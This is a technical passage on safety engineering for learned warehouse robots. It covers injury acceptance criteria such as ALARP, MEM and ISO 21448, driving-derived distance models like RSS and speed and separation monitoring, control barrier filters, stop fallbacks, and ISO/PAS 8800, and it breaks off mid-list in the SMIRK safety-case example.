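Warehouse pickers do not take a licensing test, so no official standard defines a careful and competent one. The injuries also differ, since a human picker mostly risks straining their own back, whereas a robot can crush someone else's hand.

Robots have no common unit of exposure either. Suppose one robot makes 60 picks an hour and another makes 120, and each injures one person per 6 million picks. They have the same injury rate per pick, but the second robot's hourly rate is twice as high. Neither unit measures how long anyone was within reach, so an hour in an empty aisle counts as much as an hour beside three workers.

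The formula B = M / A also needs two totals that robot makers can rarely obtain. An accident report may mention a robot, but operators generally don't publish how many hours their robots have run. Even for driverless cars, whose crashes US companies must report, IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed its driverless mileage.

There is also no settled baseline for comparison. A mobile manipulator may replace a fenced robot that almost never touches anyone, or it may be introduced at a site that had no robot.

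### As low as reasonably practicable

Some of the ways ISO 21448 lists to justify an acceptance criterion don't require a human driver as a baseline. One is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a principle from British workplace law. Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* that a company may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To test this, the company divides the cost by the benefit and compares the result with a disproportion factor, which is above 1 and rises with the risk.

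In 2003, the British safety regulator used values of £207,200 for preventing a permanently incapacitating injury, £20,500 for a serious accident and £300 for a slight one. Suppose force sensors for all 20 grippers cost £20,000, last ten years and would prevent 0.8 hand injuries in that time.

| Type of injury | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently incapacitating | £165,760 | 0.12 |
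| Serious | £16,400 | 1.2 |
| Slight | £240 | 83 |

With a disproportion factor of 2, the company would have to fit the sensors in the first two cases but not in the third. The decision therefore depends on how badly a closing gripper hurts a hand, which the team can measure. The team would find it much harder to estimate how many injuries another round of retraining would prevent, so ALARP works better for force sensors than for changes to a learned policy.

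ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk. A dangerous robot could pass if every improvement were expensive enough. Tiusanen and colleagues note that a cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk, but the team needs another criterion to decide what is intolerable. Companies can often demonstrate ALARP by following established good practice, but little exists so far for learned robot controllers.

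### At least as good as an existing system

Another principle, known by the French abbreviations GAME and GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as one that people already accept. It suits a maker replacing one driverless truck with another. Whether a mobile manipulator passes depends largely on which existing system it is compared with. Quite a dangerous robot might pass if the comparison is a busy forklift aisle, whereas almost any contact would be too much by the standard of a fenced robot.

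The word "overall" also allows one kind of harm to offset another. ISO 21448 includes a related principle, positive risk balance, which requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes. If the robots prevent 0.8 back injuries a year but crush 0.08 hands, the balance is clearly positive, even though the benefit and the risk may fall on different people. The pickers who avoid back injuries may have moved to other jobs, while those still working in the aisle are exposed to the hand injuries.

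### Injury rates for the same work

A team can use official injury statistics to estimate the existing system's injury rate. US statistics count cases per 100 full-time workers, who together work about 200,000 hours a year. Recent US warehousing rates are on the order of two cases with days away from work per 100 workers, or 10 per million worker-hours. If the team's criterion is one lost-time injury (an injury that keeps someone off work) per million robot-hours, it looks ten times stricter than that.

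However, the risk per worker-hour depends on how many people share the aisles as well as on the injury rate per robot-hour. The invented fleet's criterion allows 0.08 injuries a year. If 40 full-time staff share the aisles, they work 80,000 hours a year, so the robots add 1 injury per million worker-hours and raise the staff's existing risk by 10%. If only 10 staff remain after automation, the same 0.08 injuries add 4 per million worker-hours and raise it by 40%.

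The official rate also covers strains, falls and forklift accidents. If people struck or caught by equipment made up a fifth of the cases, the comparable rate would be 2 per million worker-hours, and the robots would increase that rate by half for the 40 staff. The statistics are useful for checking whether a criterion is plausible, but they include injuries that employers should have prevented, so matching them is a poor goal.

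### Minimum endogenous mortality

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the individual. Tiusanen and colleagues take the method from European railway standards. It begins with the lowest natural death rate in industrial countries, which is 2 × 10^−4 a year for people aged 5 to 15. It then assumes that each person is exposed to up to 20 technical systems and allows each system to add at most 5%:

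0.05 × 2 × 10^−4 = 10^−5 deaths per person per year

The method counts one death as equal to 10 major or 100 minor injuries. A single system may therefore cause each person at most 10^−4 major or 10^−3 minor injuries a year.

The fleet's 0.08 injuries per year, divided among 40 staff, come to 2 × 10^−3 per worker per year. That is twice the limit if all the injuries are minor and 20 times the limit if all are major, so the criterion fails this test even though it looked strict compared with the accident statistics.

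Doubling the staff would bring the average number of minor injuries per person down to the limit without preventing any injuries, so the team should apply MEM to the most exposed person instead. If two technicians who clear jams bear half the risk, each faces 0.02 injuries a year, which is 20 times the minor limit. The figure of 20 systems and the ratio used to convert between deaths and injuries are conventions, and a rule based on deaths is an indirect way to decide how many injuries such as crushed fingers are acceptable.

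Effectively No Fleet Incidents is the only rationale Betschinske and colleagues know of beyond those in ISO 21448. Its name suggests that it would tolerate almost no incidents across a whole fleet. The invented criterion would not meet that standard, because it allows an expected 0.8 injuries in ten years, which means a 55% chance of at least one.

### Contact limits

The force and pressure limits in ISO 10218-2 restrict how hard the robot may press on or hit a person, not how often, so the team does not need to estimate a learned policy's error rate for any contact that stays below the limit.

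Whether the robot can still do its job is a matter of mechanics. Suppose the limit for a clamped hand is 140 N. A gripper with two fingers holds a carton of mass m by friction, and while it lifts with acceleration a, each finger must press with at least

F = m(g + a) / 2μ

Holding a 12 kg carton still takes 118 N of grip force if the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, and the 140 N limit then allows an upward acceleration of at most about 1.9 m/s². If the cardboard is smoother and μ is 0.3, holding the carton still takes 196 N, which exceeds the limit. The team would then have to exclude such cartons, support them from below or protect hands in some other way.

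Contact limits leave out several kinds of harm. A robot that nudged the same worker 50 times a shift could comply with them, as could one that startled someone into falling off a step. The arm's limits also don't cover a dropped carton or a collision with the base, which has 225 J of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s if it weighs 200 kg. The team should use contact limits wherever the robot can meet them and set a tolerated rate for the remaining hazards.

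### From tolerated harm to tolerated behaviour

Injuries should be too rare to count in testing, so the team needs to translate the tolerated injury rate into a rate of hazardous behaviour. Annex C of ISO 21448 gives a formula, which Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, reproduce as

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

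A_H is the tolerated rate of harm, and R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that someone is exposed to the behaviour (E), that nobody avoids the harm (C), and that the result is an injury of the relevant severity (S).

Suppose that someone is within reach in 10% of cases, fails to get away in half of those and then suffers a lost-time injury in 10%. With A_H at 10^−6 per robot-hour,

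R_HB = 10^−6 / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 2 × 10^−4

This allows one hazardous behaviour per 5,000 robot-hours, or 16 a year for the fleet. If people are within reach half the time, the exposure is 0.5 and the tolerated rate falls to one per 25,000 robot-hours, or about three a year. The same robot and software could therefore be acceptable in a quiet warehouse but unacceptable in a busy one. The tolerated rate also determines how many hours of testing the team needs.

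Putze and colleagues make three criticisms of the formula that all matter for robots. One is that several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm, so the team must add up their contributions. If the team allowed each of five behaviours (clamping, striking, dropping a load, swinging a load and tipping over) once per 5,000 robot-hours, with the same three probabilities, the total would be five injuries per million robot-hours instead of one.

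They also object to the conditional probabilities, because the chance of avoiding harm can depend on the behaviour and on what triggered it. The brown glove shows how large the error can be. At the assumed rate of one grasp in 100,000 robot-hours, the average probabilities above would give

10^−5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10^−8 injuries per robot-hour,

or 5% of the criterion. But a hand is always present when a glove is the trigger, and nobody can pull it free. Exposure and failure to avoid the harm are both 1, so the rate is 10^−5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 10^−6. The glove alone uses up the whole criterion.

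Their third objection is that the formula treats exposure as a known quantity, although the machine can influence it. If a policy often jams cartons, people have to go to the bin more often to clear the jams. An update that halves the rate of wrong grasps but doubles the number of jams may therefore leave the injury rate unchanged. The team has to remeasure exposure after each significant update.

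Putze and colleagues found that none of the relevant clauses of ISO 21448 requires a team to quantify risk, so a team without usable exposure data could argue qualitatively. But it would then struggle to explain why six bad restarts in 200 were acceptable or too many.

### Amazon's 98% threshold

Teams are often tempted to set a threshold for something easier to measure than injuries, such as hazard detection. Negri's proposed requirements for an Amazon warehouse robot include detecting at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, so if each scenario contained one hazard, a robot could miss 1,000 and still pass.

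The team can't judge risk from the percentage without knowing how often the robot meets a hazard. If each hazard is a person within braking distance and each miss means the robot fails to stop, someone is always exposed. With the same values of 0.5 and 0.1 as before, the criterion then allows one miss per 50,000 robot-hours.

| Encounters per robot-hour | Misses a year for the invented fleet at 98% | Detection needed to meet the criterion |
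|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 | 99.9998% |
| 0.1 | 160 | 99.98% |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 98% |

A detection rate of 98% would be enough if each robot met a person once every 1,000 hours. Negri's robot works among people continuously, so the first row is probably closer to its situation.

The calculation may be too harsh. The slides do not define exactly what counts as a missed hazard. If a miss lasts for only one camera image, the robot can detect the hazard in the next image, a thirtieth of a second later. A separate protective stop would also catch many of the people that the neural network missed. With ten encounters an hour, the stop would have to fail in no more than one in 10,000 of the cases the network missed. Dust or a blocked view could affect both systems at once, so the team can't assume that their misses are independent.

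An average can also hide a group of people the robot never detects. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 scenarios show workers in yellow vests, and the network misses all of them but nobody else. The robot scores 98%, but in a warehouse where a fifth of the staff wear yellow, it would miss one person in five. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing driving automation, sets a limit on hazardous behaviour within each set of scenarios and combines that limit with exposure to the set. For Amazon's robot, this would mean separate thresholds for people in different clothing, in poor light or behind other robots, each based on how often the robot encounters them.

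The other proposed thresholds need the same treatment. Negri would accept a position error of 0.2 m or more for up to 1% of the time, which is harmless in an open hall but not beside a workstation. At least 95% of safety interventions must succeed, and fewer than 2% may create a new hazard. If each robot in the invented fleet intervened once an hour, the 2% limit would still permit almost 1,600 new hazards a year. The limit on stopping time is easier to connect to harm. The stop command must come within 150 ms in every case, and a robot moving at 2.0 m/s travels 0.3 m in that time, which the team can add to the braking distance.

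### Who sets the number

Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 gives a numerical acceptance criterion, so a robot maker usually chooses one, within applicable law, before it knows the site. But exposure depends on the warehouse, so the maker can't determine the injury rate alone. It would be better for the maker to state a rate of hazardous behaviour, and for the operator to calculate the resulting injury rate for its own staff and decide whether to accept it.

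The people at risk have had more of a say in automated driving. The British government opened its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) to any member of the public and told readers they needed no technical expertise. It also published *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a study in which members of the public discussed how safe the vehicles should be.

Warehouse workers have less say over the criterion. EU law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on health and safety, but it doesn't give them a veto, and consultation might not start until the employer has bought the robots. The operator should discuss the criterion with staff before then, in terms they can judge. "One lost-time injury in this building every 12.5 years" is easier to discuss than 10^−6 per robot-hour. Staff can also correct the assumptions, since they know how often people reach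 into bins and who clears the jams.

Care home residents and pedestrians who share a pavement with delivery robots have no employer to consult them about the risk, and they aren't paid to accept it. Some are children or frail adults, for whom a limit meant for working adults may be too high. A manufacturer that moves its robot from warehouses into such places can't reuse the criterion that warehouse staff accepted. It needs a new one, preferably set by a public authority that has consulted the people who live there.

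## Bounding robot motion with formal safety models from driving

Even after agreeing on a tolerated rate of hazardous behaviour, a maker may be unable to show that its policy stays below that rate. One workaround is to leave the policy unchanged and put a small, separate program, called a safety filter, between it and the motors. The filter checks each command against a limit set by an equation, such as the minimum distance for the current speed, and slows or alters any command that would break the limit.

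The policy can then be wrong without anyone getting hurt, provided that the equation follows from its assumptions and those assumptions (how fast people walk, how hard the robot can brake) are true on the site. The measured positions and speeds must also be accurate, and the program must run reliably, which is what an integrity level is for.

The best-known equations of this kind come from automated driving. Robot safety has its own equation, which can give a very different distance for the same machine.

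### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the self-driving technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). (Negri's slides on Amazon's warehouse robot use the same abbreviation for a run-time safety supervisor.) They argued that test driving could not establish that a car's decisions were safe. Demonstrating a fatality rate of 10^−9 per hour would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would restart whenever the planning software changed. They instead wrote equations for the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

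RSS formalises five rules of common sense. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should be careful where visibility is poor, and should avoid any accident that they can avoid without causing another. For one vehicle following another in a lane, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

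or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v_r ρ, the distance that the rear vehicle covers at speed v_r during its response time ρ.
- ½ a ρ², the extra distance if it is accelerating at its maximum rate a when the danger arises.
- (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b, its braking distance from that higher speed, where b is the weakest braking it may use.
- v_f² / 2B, the distance that the front vehicle still travels from speed v_f, where B is the hardest braking the rear vehicle has to expect from it.

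The hypothetical warehouse robot travels at 1.5 m/s, with a response time of 0.2 s, acceleration of 1 m/s² and braking of 2 m/s². For a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero and the distance is 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.72 = 1.04 m. If the obstacle is another robot driving ahead at 1.5 m/s that brakes at no more than 3 m/s², the last term subtracts 0.38 m, leaving 0.67 m. The acceleration terms suit a learned policy because the filter can't rely on the policy having begun to slow down.

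When the gap falls below d_min, the situation is dangerous and each vehicle must make a proper response. The rear vehicle may do anything up to its maximum acceleration during the response time, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already stopped, it must stay stopped. The front vehicle must not brake harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear vehicle that follows these rules never hits the one in front, because each dangerous episode starts from a safe gap and ends in another safe gap or a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and turns the model into code that keeps the proven properties. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that someone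 can check than about how to drive.

A larger B makes the model safer, because fewer real drivers will brake harder than that, but it forces the car to leave longer gaps. If B is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Because the parameters involve this trade-off, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set their values.

The model also includes a rule for blame, under which an agent that failed to give its proper response is responsible for the collision. If every agent complies with the model, no collision occurs. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this rule can misplace responsibility when a vehicle departs from its proper response and thereby helps other road users. In a warehouse, a plainer objection is that machinery safety requires the manufacturer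 to deal with foreseeable mistakes by workers, so proving that a worker stepped out too late doesn't make a crushed foot acceptable. A robot maker can use the model's rules for distance and response without its rule for blame.

### Claimed space and foreseeable behaviour

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a rival model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Each road user has a safety procedure, usually braking firmly to a standstill. Its claimed set is the space it could occupy at each moment during that procedure. Road users must start their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap. A claimed set does not grow while the procedure runs, so sets that are separate at the start stay separate, which keeps the vehicles apart.

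The Safety Force Field treats forward and sideways motion together and does not depend on lanes. NVIDIA gives the example of a car park, where which direction counts as sideways is unclear. The model can also represent a pedestrian as someone who might run in any direction at full speed, which Nistér and colleagues acknowledge makes the car drive conservatively.

Both models need assumptions about what other people might do. IEEE 2846-2022 defines a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour for a set of driving scenarios (IEEE, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*). The assumptions concern kinematic properties, such as speed and acceleration, of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), gives ways to choose and validate values for these assumptions, and IEEE has approved an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025.

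The standard applies to road vehicles, so a robot team can borrow its approach but has to write its own list. For the invented warehouse, the list might include walking at up to 1.6 m/s, moving a hand at up to 2 m/s, turning round without warning and kneeling behind a carton. The team would then watch the site to see whether anyone exceeds those speeds, for example by running to catch a falling box.

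### Speed and separation monitoring

Robot safety starts from a similar question and gives the person less to do. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, includes a rule called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must keep far enough from a person to be able to stop before contact. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) set out the terms of the protective separation distance:

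S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person walks towards the robot at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. If no sensor measures the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 m/s. The robot travels v_r T_r while reacting and S_s while stopping. The intrusion distance C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, respectively.

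At 1.5 m/s with the same reaction time and braking, the base takes 0.75 s and 0.56 m to brake to a stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.95 = 1.52 m during the 0.95 s of reaction and braking, and the base covers 0.30 m while reacting, so S_p is about 2.38 m before the last three terms. Those terms can be large. If a scanner detects only legs, an arm may extend 0.85 m ahead of them, and adding that and 0.1 m for measurement error brings the distance to 3.33 m.

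The robot formula adds 1.52 m for the person's walking, which the driving calculation left out because its obstacle was stationary. The robot formula also omits the driving formula's acceleration terms, which add 0.18 m, so the two results differ by 1.34 m. But RSS is not always more lenient, because for pedestrians it adds the distance they might cover before they stop. Using a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate this distance as 0.50 m for someone standing. Their figure of roughly 15 m for someone running at 10 km/h does not follow from the same values, which give about 5 m. The table applies these values to the warehouse base, without allowances for intrusion or measurement error.

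| What the person or obstacle might do | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle (RSS) | 1.04 m |
| Person standing, who may start to walk and then stop (RSS) | 1.54 m |
| Person approaching at a steady 1.6 m/s (separation monitoring) | 2.38 m |
| Person who may run at 3 m/s in any direction until the base stops | 3.71 m |
| Person approaching at 1.6 m/s, who may speed up and then stop (RSS) | 3.78 m |

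RSS relies on the pedestrian eventually reacting, whereas separation monitoring assumes they keep walking until the robot has stopped. The second assumption is better for a workplace, where a person carrying a large box may never see the robot. The acceleration terms from RSS are still worth borrowing. If the policy can speed up the robot during the 0.2 s reaction time, the separation distance grows from 2.38 to 2.72 m, so the team should either add the extra 0.34 m or block acceleration whenever someone is near.

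### What has moved beyond cars

In drone and air-taxi research, *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS following distance to work out how far apart aircraft should arrive at shared points in an urban flight corridor. It assumes that each aircraft's collision-avoidance system can carry out the proper response by braking at a comfortable rate. The car model carries over almost unchanged because a one-way corridor is similar to a traffic lane.

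The same reasoning would work for robots queuing in a one-way aisle, and may work better than on a road because one company owns all the robots and can measure how hard each model brakes. A robot that hits a shelf stops faster than any brake could stop it, so where such a collision is possible, the team should use 1.04 m instead of 0.67 m.

There seems to be no comparable adaptation of RSS for robot arms or for ground robots that move among people. Researchers in those areas have mostly built their own models. *FRESHR-GSI* (2025) presents a general safety model for mobile robots moving among several people, and *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes earlier work that surrounds each robot with moving safety fields of different danger levels.

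### Control barrier functions on learned policies

Most current filters for learned policies use control barrier functions instead. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then lets h shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The filter picks the command that satisfies this condition and is closest to the policy's output. If the policy's output already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

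Suppose the base must stay 0.5 m from an obstacle at distance d, so that h = d − 0.5, and α is 1 per second. Driving towards a stationary obstacle at speed v reduces h at rate v, so the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The base may do 1.5 m/s at a distance of 2 m but only 0.5 m/s at 1 m. It slows gradually, and the braking never exceeds 1.5 m/s², which is within its ability. (A real filter would also have to allow for the 0.2 s reaction.)

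With a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the rule tightens to v ≤ d − 2.1. The base can move at full speed only if the person is at least 3.6 m away, and it has to reverse if they are closer than 2.1 m. If another worker is standing behind it, no command satisfies both limits. The guarantee holds only while a permitted command exists, and the designer has to prove that one does for each robot and site.

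Several groups have attached such filters to vision-language-action models. *VLSA* (2025) adds a geometric layer that constrains the arm's commands at runtime so that it avoids obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes both that work and filters by Brunke and colleagues that enforce constraints based on the meaning of a scene without modifying the policy. *VLPSA* (2026) targets full-body safety, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) targets multi-link arms near moving hazards.

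Some limits are hard to write as geometry, such as not spilling the contents of an open bag. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a neural network learned the barrier, and a safety filter using that barrier ran on a real arm controlled from camera images. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. With a simpler filter that only switches between the original command and a safe one, the arm lifted the bag least but could move very little along the table. Speed was also a problem. When the filter used a large predictive model to judge each possible action, it could not evaluate even 50 actions on a graphics processor, whereas a version that skipped the prediction could evaluate thousands in 10 ms.

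A learned barrier loses part of the filter's intended benefit because its limit, like the policy, depends on training data. Reviewers therefore face the same questions about unfamiliar scenes as they did with the policy. The barrier may still prevent many spills, but the team should not rely on it to protect people from injury.

*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the opposite problem, filters that are too cautious. It fits barrier functions to real driving data to capture how much each road user normally does to avoid a collision, so the car need not plan for worst-case behavior from everyone. This makes sense where all parties have duties under traffic law. Warehouse data would probably show workers jumping out of the way of robots, and a filter trained on it would rely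 on them to keep doing so.

### Where the driving models stop fitting

Warehouse aisles resemble lanes, but the open floor around a packing station does not. RSS handles places without lanes by comparing possible paths in two dimensions. This method assumes that vehicles travel roughly along circles whose curvature changes at a limited rate. A robot base that can turn on the spot breaks that assumption because the curvature of its path becomes infinite. The Safety Force Field would need a new safety procedure for such a base but could keep its principle.

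Walking speed also doesn't describe everything people do at close range, such as reaching into the gripper's path. Suppose a gripper needs 0.2 s to react and 0.1 s to stop. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.6 m in that time, so anyone standing nearer than that can get a hand between the gripper's fingers before they stop, even if the sensors see everything. To prevent this by distance alone, the robot would have to stand still whenever someone was within arm's reach of the bin.

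The filter has to check more distances for an arm than for a car. A car moves roughly as a single box, while an arm has an elbow, a wrist, a gripper and a load, each with its own speed. If the team models the robot as nine parts and each of three nearby people as ten, the filter has to compare 270 distances in every cycle. A computer can manage that, but satisfying all the limits at once is harder. RSS calculates a separate braking constraint for each other vehicle and applies the strictest, which is safe because braking for one car never conflicts with braking for another. An arm's constraints can conflict, because swinging the elbow away from one worker may push the gripper towards another.

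Some published calculations for robot arms show how a separation-distance formula can mislead. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) reduces the problem to one dimension and obtains about 0.8 m, measured from the robot's base, for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 m/s. If the gripper extended 0.5 m towards the operator, only 0.3 m would be left. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates 0.236 m for a larger UR10e arm, before allowances for the sensor. Its example combines a speed of 5 m/s with a stopping distance of 50 mm, which would require a deceleration of 250 m/s², about 25 times gravity. An arm that slowed evenly over the stated 100 ms would travel 250 mm, which raises the result to 0.44 m. A safety case needs stopping distances measured with the heaviest load and the arm extended.

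*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) notes that speed and separation monitoring does not allow contact with a person. A picking robot, however, has to touch cartons. The filter therefore has to exempt the carton from its distance limit, which requires something to decide which object is the carton.

Every proof above takes the positions of people as given. If the filter uses the same camera image as the policy and makes the same recognition error, it will treat the brown glove as a parcel and let the gripper close on it. A filter that uses the policy's internal attention (the weights showing which parts of an image the network is using), as in *Your Model Already Knows*, may inherit the error. For the base, the team can avoid the problem by treating everything a laser scanner detects as an obstacle. That isn't possible inside the bin, so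 the force cap has to protect the hand there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize that the planning proof depends on sensing. They propose redundant sensing subsystems and claim that about 10^5 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. The estimate depends on the subsystems failing independently, which a warehouse team would have to show for its own cameras and scanners.

The distance to the robot's surface does not account for hazards from the load. A carton 60 cm long in the gripper can move the dangerous edge outward by up to 60 cm, so the filter has to add the carton's outline to the arm's. The filter can get the carton's dimensions from the order software, but it has no similar source for detecting that the carton is leaking or that someone left a cup of coffee on top.

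### When stopping is not the safe response

RSS and separation monitoring both end with the machine at a standstill. This completes the safety argument only if standstill is a fallback state, one the machine can stay in until help arrives without endangering anyone. A robot holding something may not be able to reach such a state immediately.

If the power fails while a hand is trapped, the gripper either keeps clamping the hand or drops the carton. The warehouse's ranked rules require the robot to put the carton down before opening the gripper, unless it can see that the floor is clear. Putting the carton down takes motor power and working control for several seconds after the alarm, so a stop that cuts the power immediately would prevent it.

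Stopping the arm too hard can throw the load. With the invented clamping limit of 140 N per finger and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip can support a 12 kg carton against a total acceleration of 11.7 m/s². Gravity accounts for 9.81 m/s² vertically, and because the two combine at right angles, about 6.3 m/s² remains for a horizontal stop parallel to the finger surfaces. From 1 m/s, the arm then needs at least 0.16 s and 8 cm to stop. An emergency stop in 0.1 s would make the carton slip. The separation formula therefore has to use a braking value that the load can withstand, which may be much lower than what the motors can deliver.

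Before a two-wheeled balancing robot can brake, it must drive its wheels forward, ahead of its body, so that it leans back. Slowing down at 2 m/s² requires a lean of about 12°. The acceleration terms in RSS, which look pessimistic for an ordinary base, describe this initial forward motion rather well. Cutting the power is worse, because a tilt of 1° then grows to 30° in roughly 1.3 s if the robot's mass sits about a metre above the axle. The fallback might instead be to stay in place under power and lower a support leg, which would make the balance controller part of the safety function.

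The invented picker needs several fallbacks, and the filter has to know which one applies:

| Situation when the limit is reached | Fallback | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Base driving, arm folded | Brake at 2 m/s² and stand | Brakes |
| Base driving, arm extended with a heavy carton | Brake gently while drawing the arm in | Arm power and a longer separation distance |
| Carton over the bin, nobody touching it | Hold still with the power on | Motors and grip force |
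| Gripper pressing on a person | Put the carton down, then open | Arm power and a view of the shelf |

A distance sensor can't distinguish the cases in the bottom two rows, because a person is very close in both. The gripper would need a force or touch sensor to tell them apart.

### The cost of keeping a distance

Stopping robots farther from people loses more working time, but how much depends on the alternative. *Modelling of Ultrawideband Propagation Scenarios for Safe Human-Robot Interaction in Warehouse Environment* (2020) points out that a fenced warehouse has to shut down part or all of the system whenever someone crosses the barrier. *UWB Propagation Characteristics of Human-to-Robot Communication in Automated Collaborative Warehouse* (2020) describes a related concept in which people wear radio transceivers so that robots can stop 6 m away. On an open floor, a circle of that radius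 has more than six times the area of one with a radius of 2.38 m, but stopping the robots within it still halts fewer of them than closing a whole zone.

Slowing down costs less than stopping. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of three zones, in which the robot runs at full speed, at reduced speed or not at all. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) instead converts the current distance S into a speed limit that changes continuously. With braking a, solving the separation formula for the robot's speed gives

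v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a T_r − v_h

If C is zero, the example base may drive at up to 1.27 m/s when a person is 2 m away, 0.59 m/s at 1 m and 0.17 m/s at 0.5 m. At 0.32 m it must stand still, because the person could cover that distance during the reaction time alone. The same limits apply at blind corners, so if someone could appear 1 m ahead, the base should arrive at no more than 0.59 m/s.

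If people come close enough to stop each robot six times an hour, for 20 s each time, the robot loses two minutes and about 2 of its 60 picks, which most operators would accept. With 60 such stops an hour, it would lose 20 picks, and someone would eventually propose using a lower walking speed in the formula. The team should resist that and reduce the encounters instead, for example by scheduling restocking for hours when the robots are elsewhere. It could also let the arm keep moving slowly within the contact-force limits, if the tool and load permit contact.

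The CEO of 3Laws, a company that sells barrier-function software, argues in Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) that abrupt halts can also damage equipment and create bottlenecks. He has an interest in the conclusion, but the two approaches are easy to combine. A simple distance monitor with an integrity level can stop the robot when necessary, while a barrier filter above it adjusts the policy's commands early enough to make stops rare. The safety argument then depends only on the monitor.

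Fewer stops also mean fewer restarts, which matters because the arm swung towards a person in 3% of restarts in the invented tests. At six stops an hour, the fleet would make 480,000 restarts a year and about 14,400 such swings, while the tolerated total is 16 hazardous behaviours. Without the separate program that first moves the arm slowly to a standard pose, adding the distance monitor could make the warehouse more dangerous. A barrier filter can cause a milder version of this problem, because each correction may leave the arm in a position that no demonstration covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by using more diverse demonstrations for policies that will run behind a safety filter. The team should therefore train and test the policy with its filter switched on.

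## Developing the learned component under ISO/PAS 8800

A distance monitor can stop the warehouse robot's base, and a force cap can protect a hand while the gripper lifts light cartons. Neither protects a hand when a heavy, smooth carton needs more grip force than the clamping limit allows. If the warehouse keeps such cartons, safety depends partly on the policy, which the team has to build to meet safety requirements.

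ISO/PAS 8800 sets out the order of that work. Each clause on developing and operating the AI system ends with a list of work products, the documents and results a team must be able to show. The table applies the main steps to the invented picker.

| Step | Clause | What the team should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | 9 | Measurable limits on the policy's behaviour, and the inputs they apply to |
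| Technology and architecture | 10 | A design showing which hazards the policy controls and which a separate function controls |
| Data | 11 | Requirements for the demonstrations, the recordings and the results of checking them |
| Verification and validation | 12 | Test results for the policy alone and for the whole robot |
| Safety analysis | 13 | Causes of the errors found, with remedies |
| Assurance argument | 8 | Claims, evidence and assumptions |
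| Operation | 14 | A monitoring plan, field data and rules for retraining and new approval |

In ISO/PAS 8800, the clause on the assurance argument comes before the clauses on the work that supplies its evidence. A team should also draft the argument early, to see which evidence is missing.

### SMIRK, a complete chain for a pedestrian detector

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a full safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians in a driving simulator. They worked before ISO/PAS 8800 existed and combined SOTIF with AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning. AMLAS has six stages, from scoping to deployment, and produces 34 artefacts. The chain runs like this:

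1. The car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. The network must therefore identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. An anomaly detector must reject input unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.
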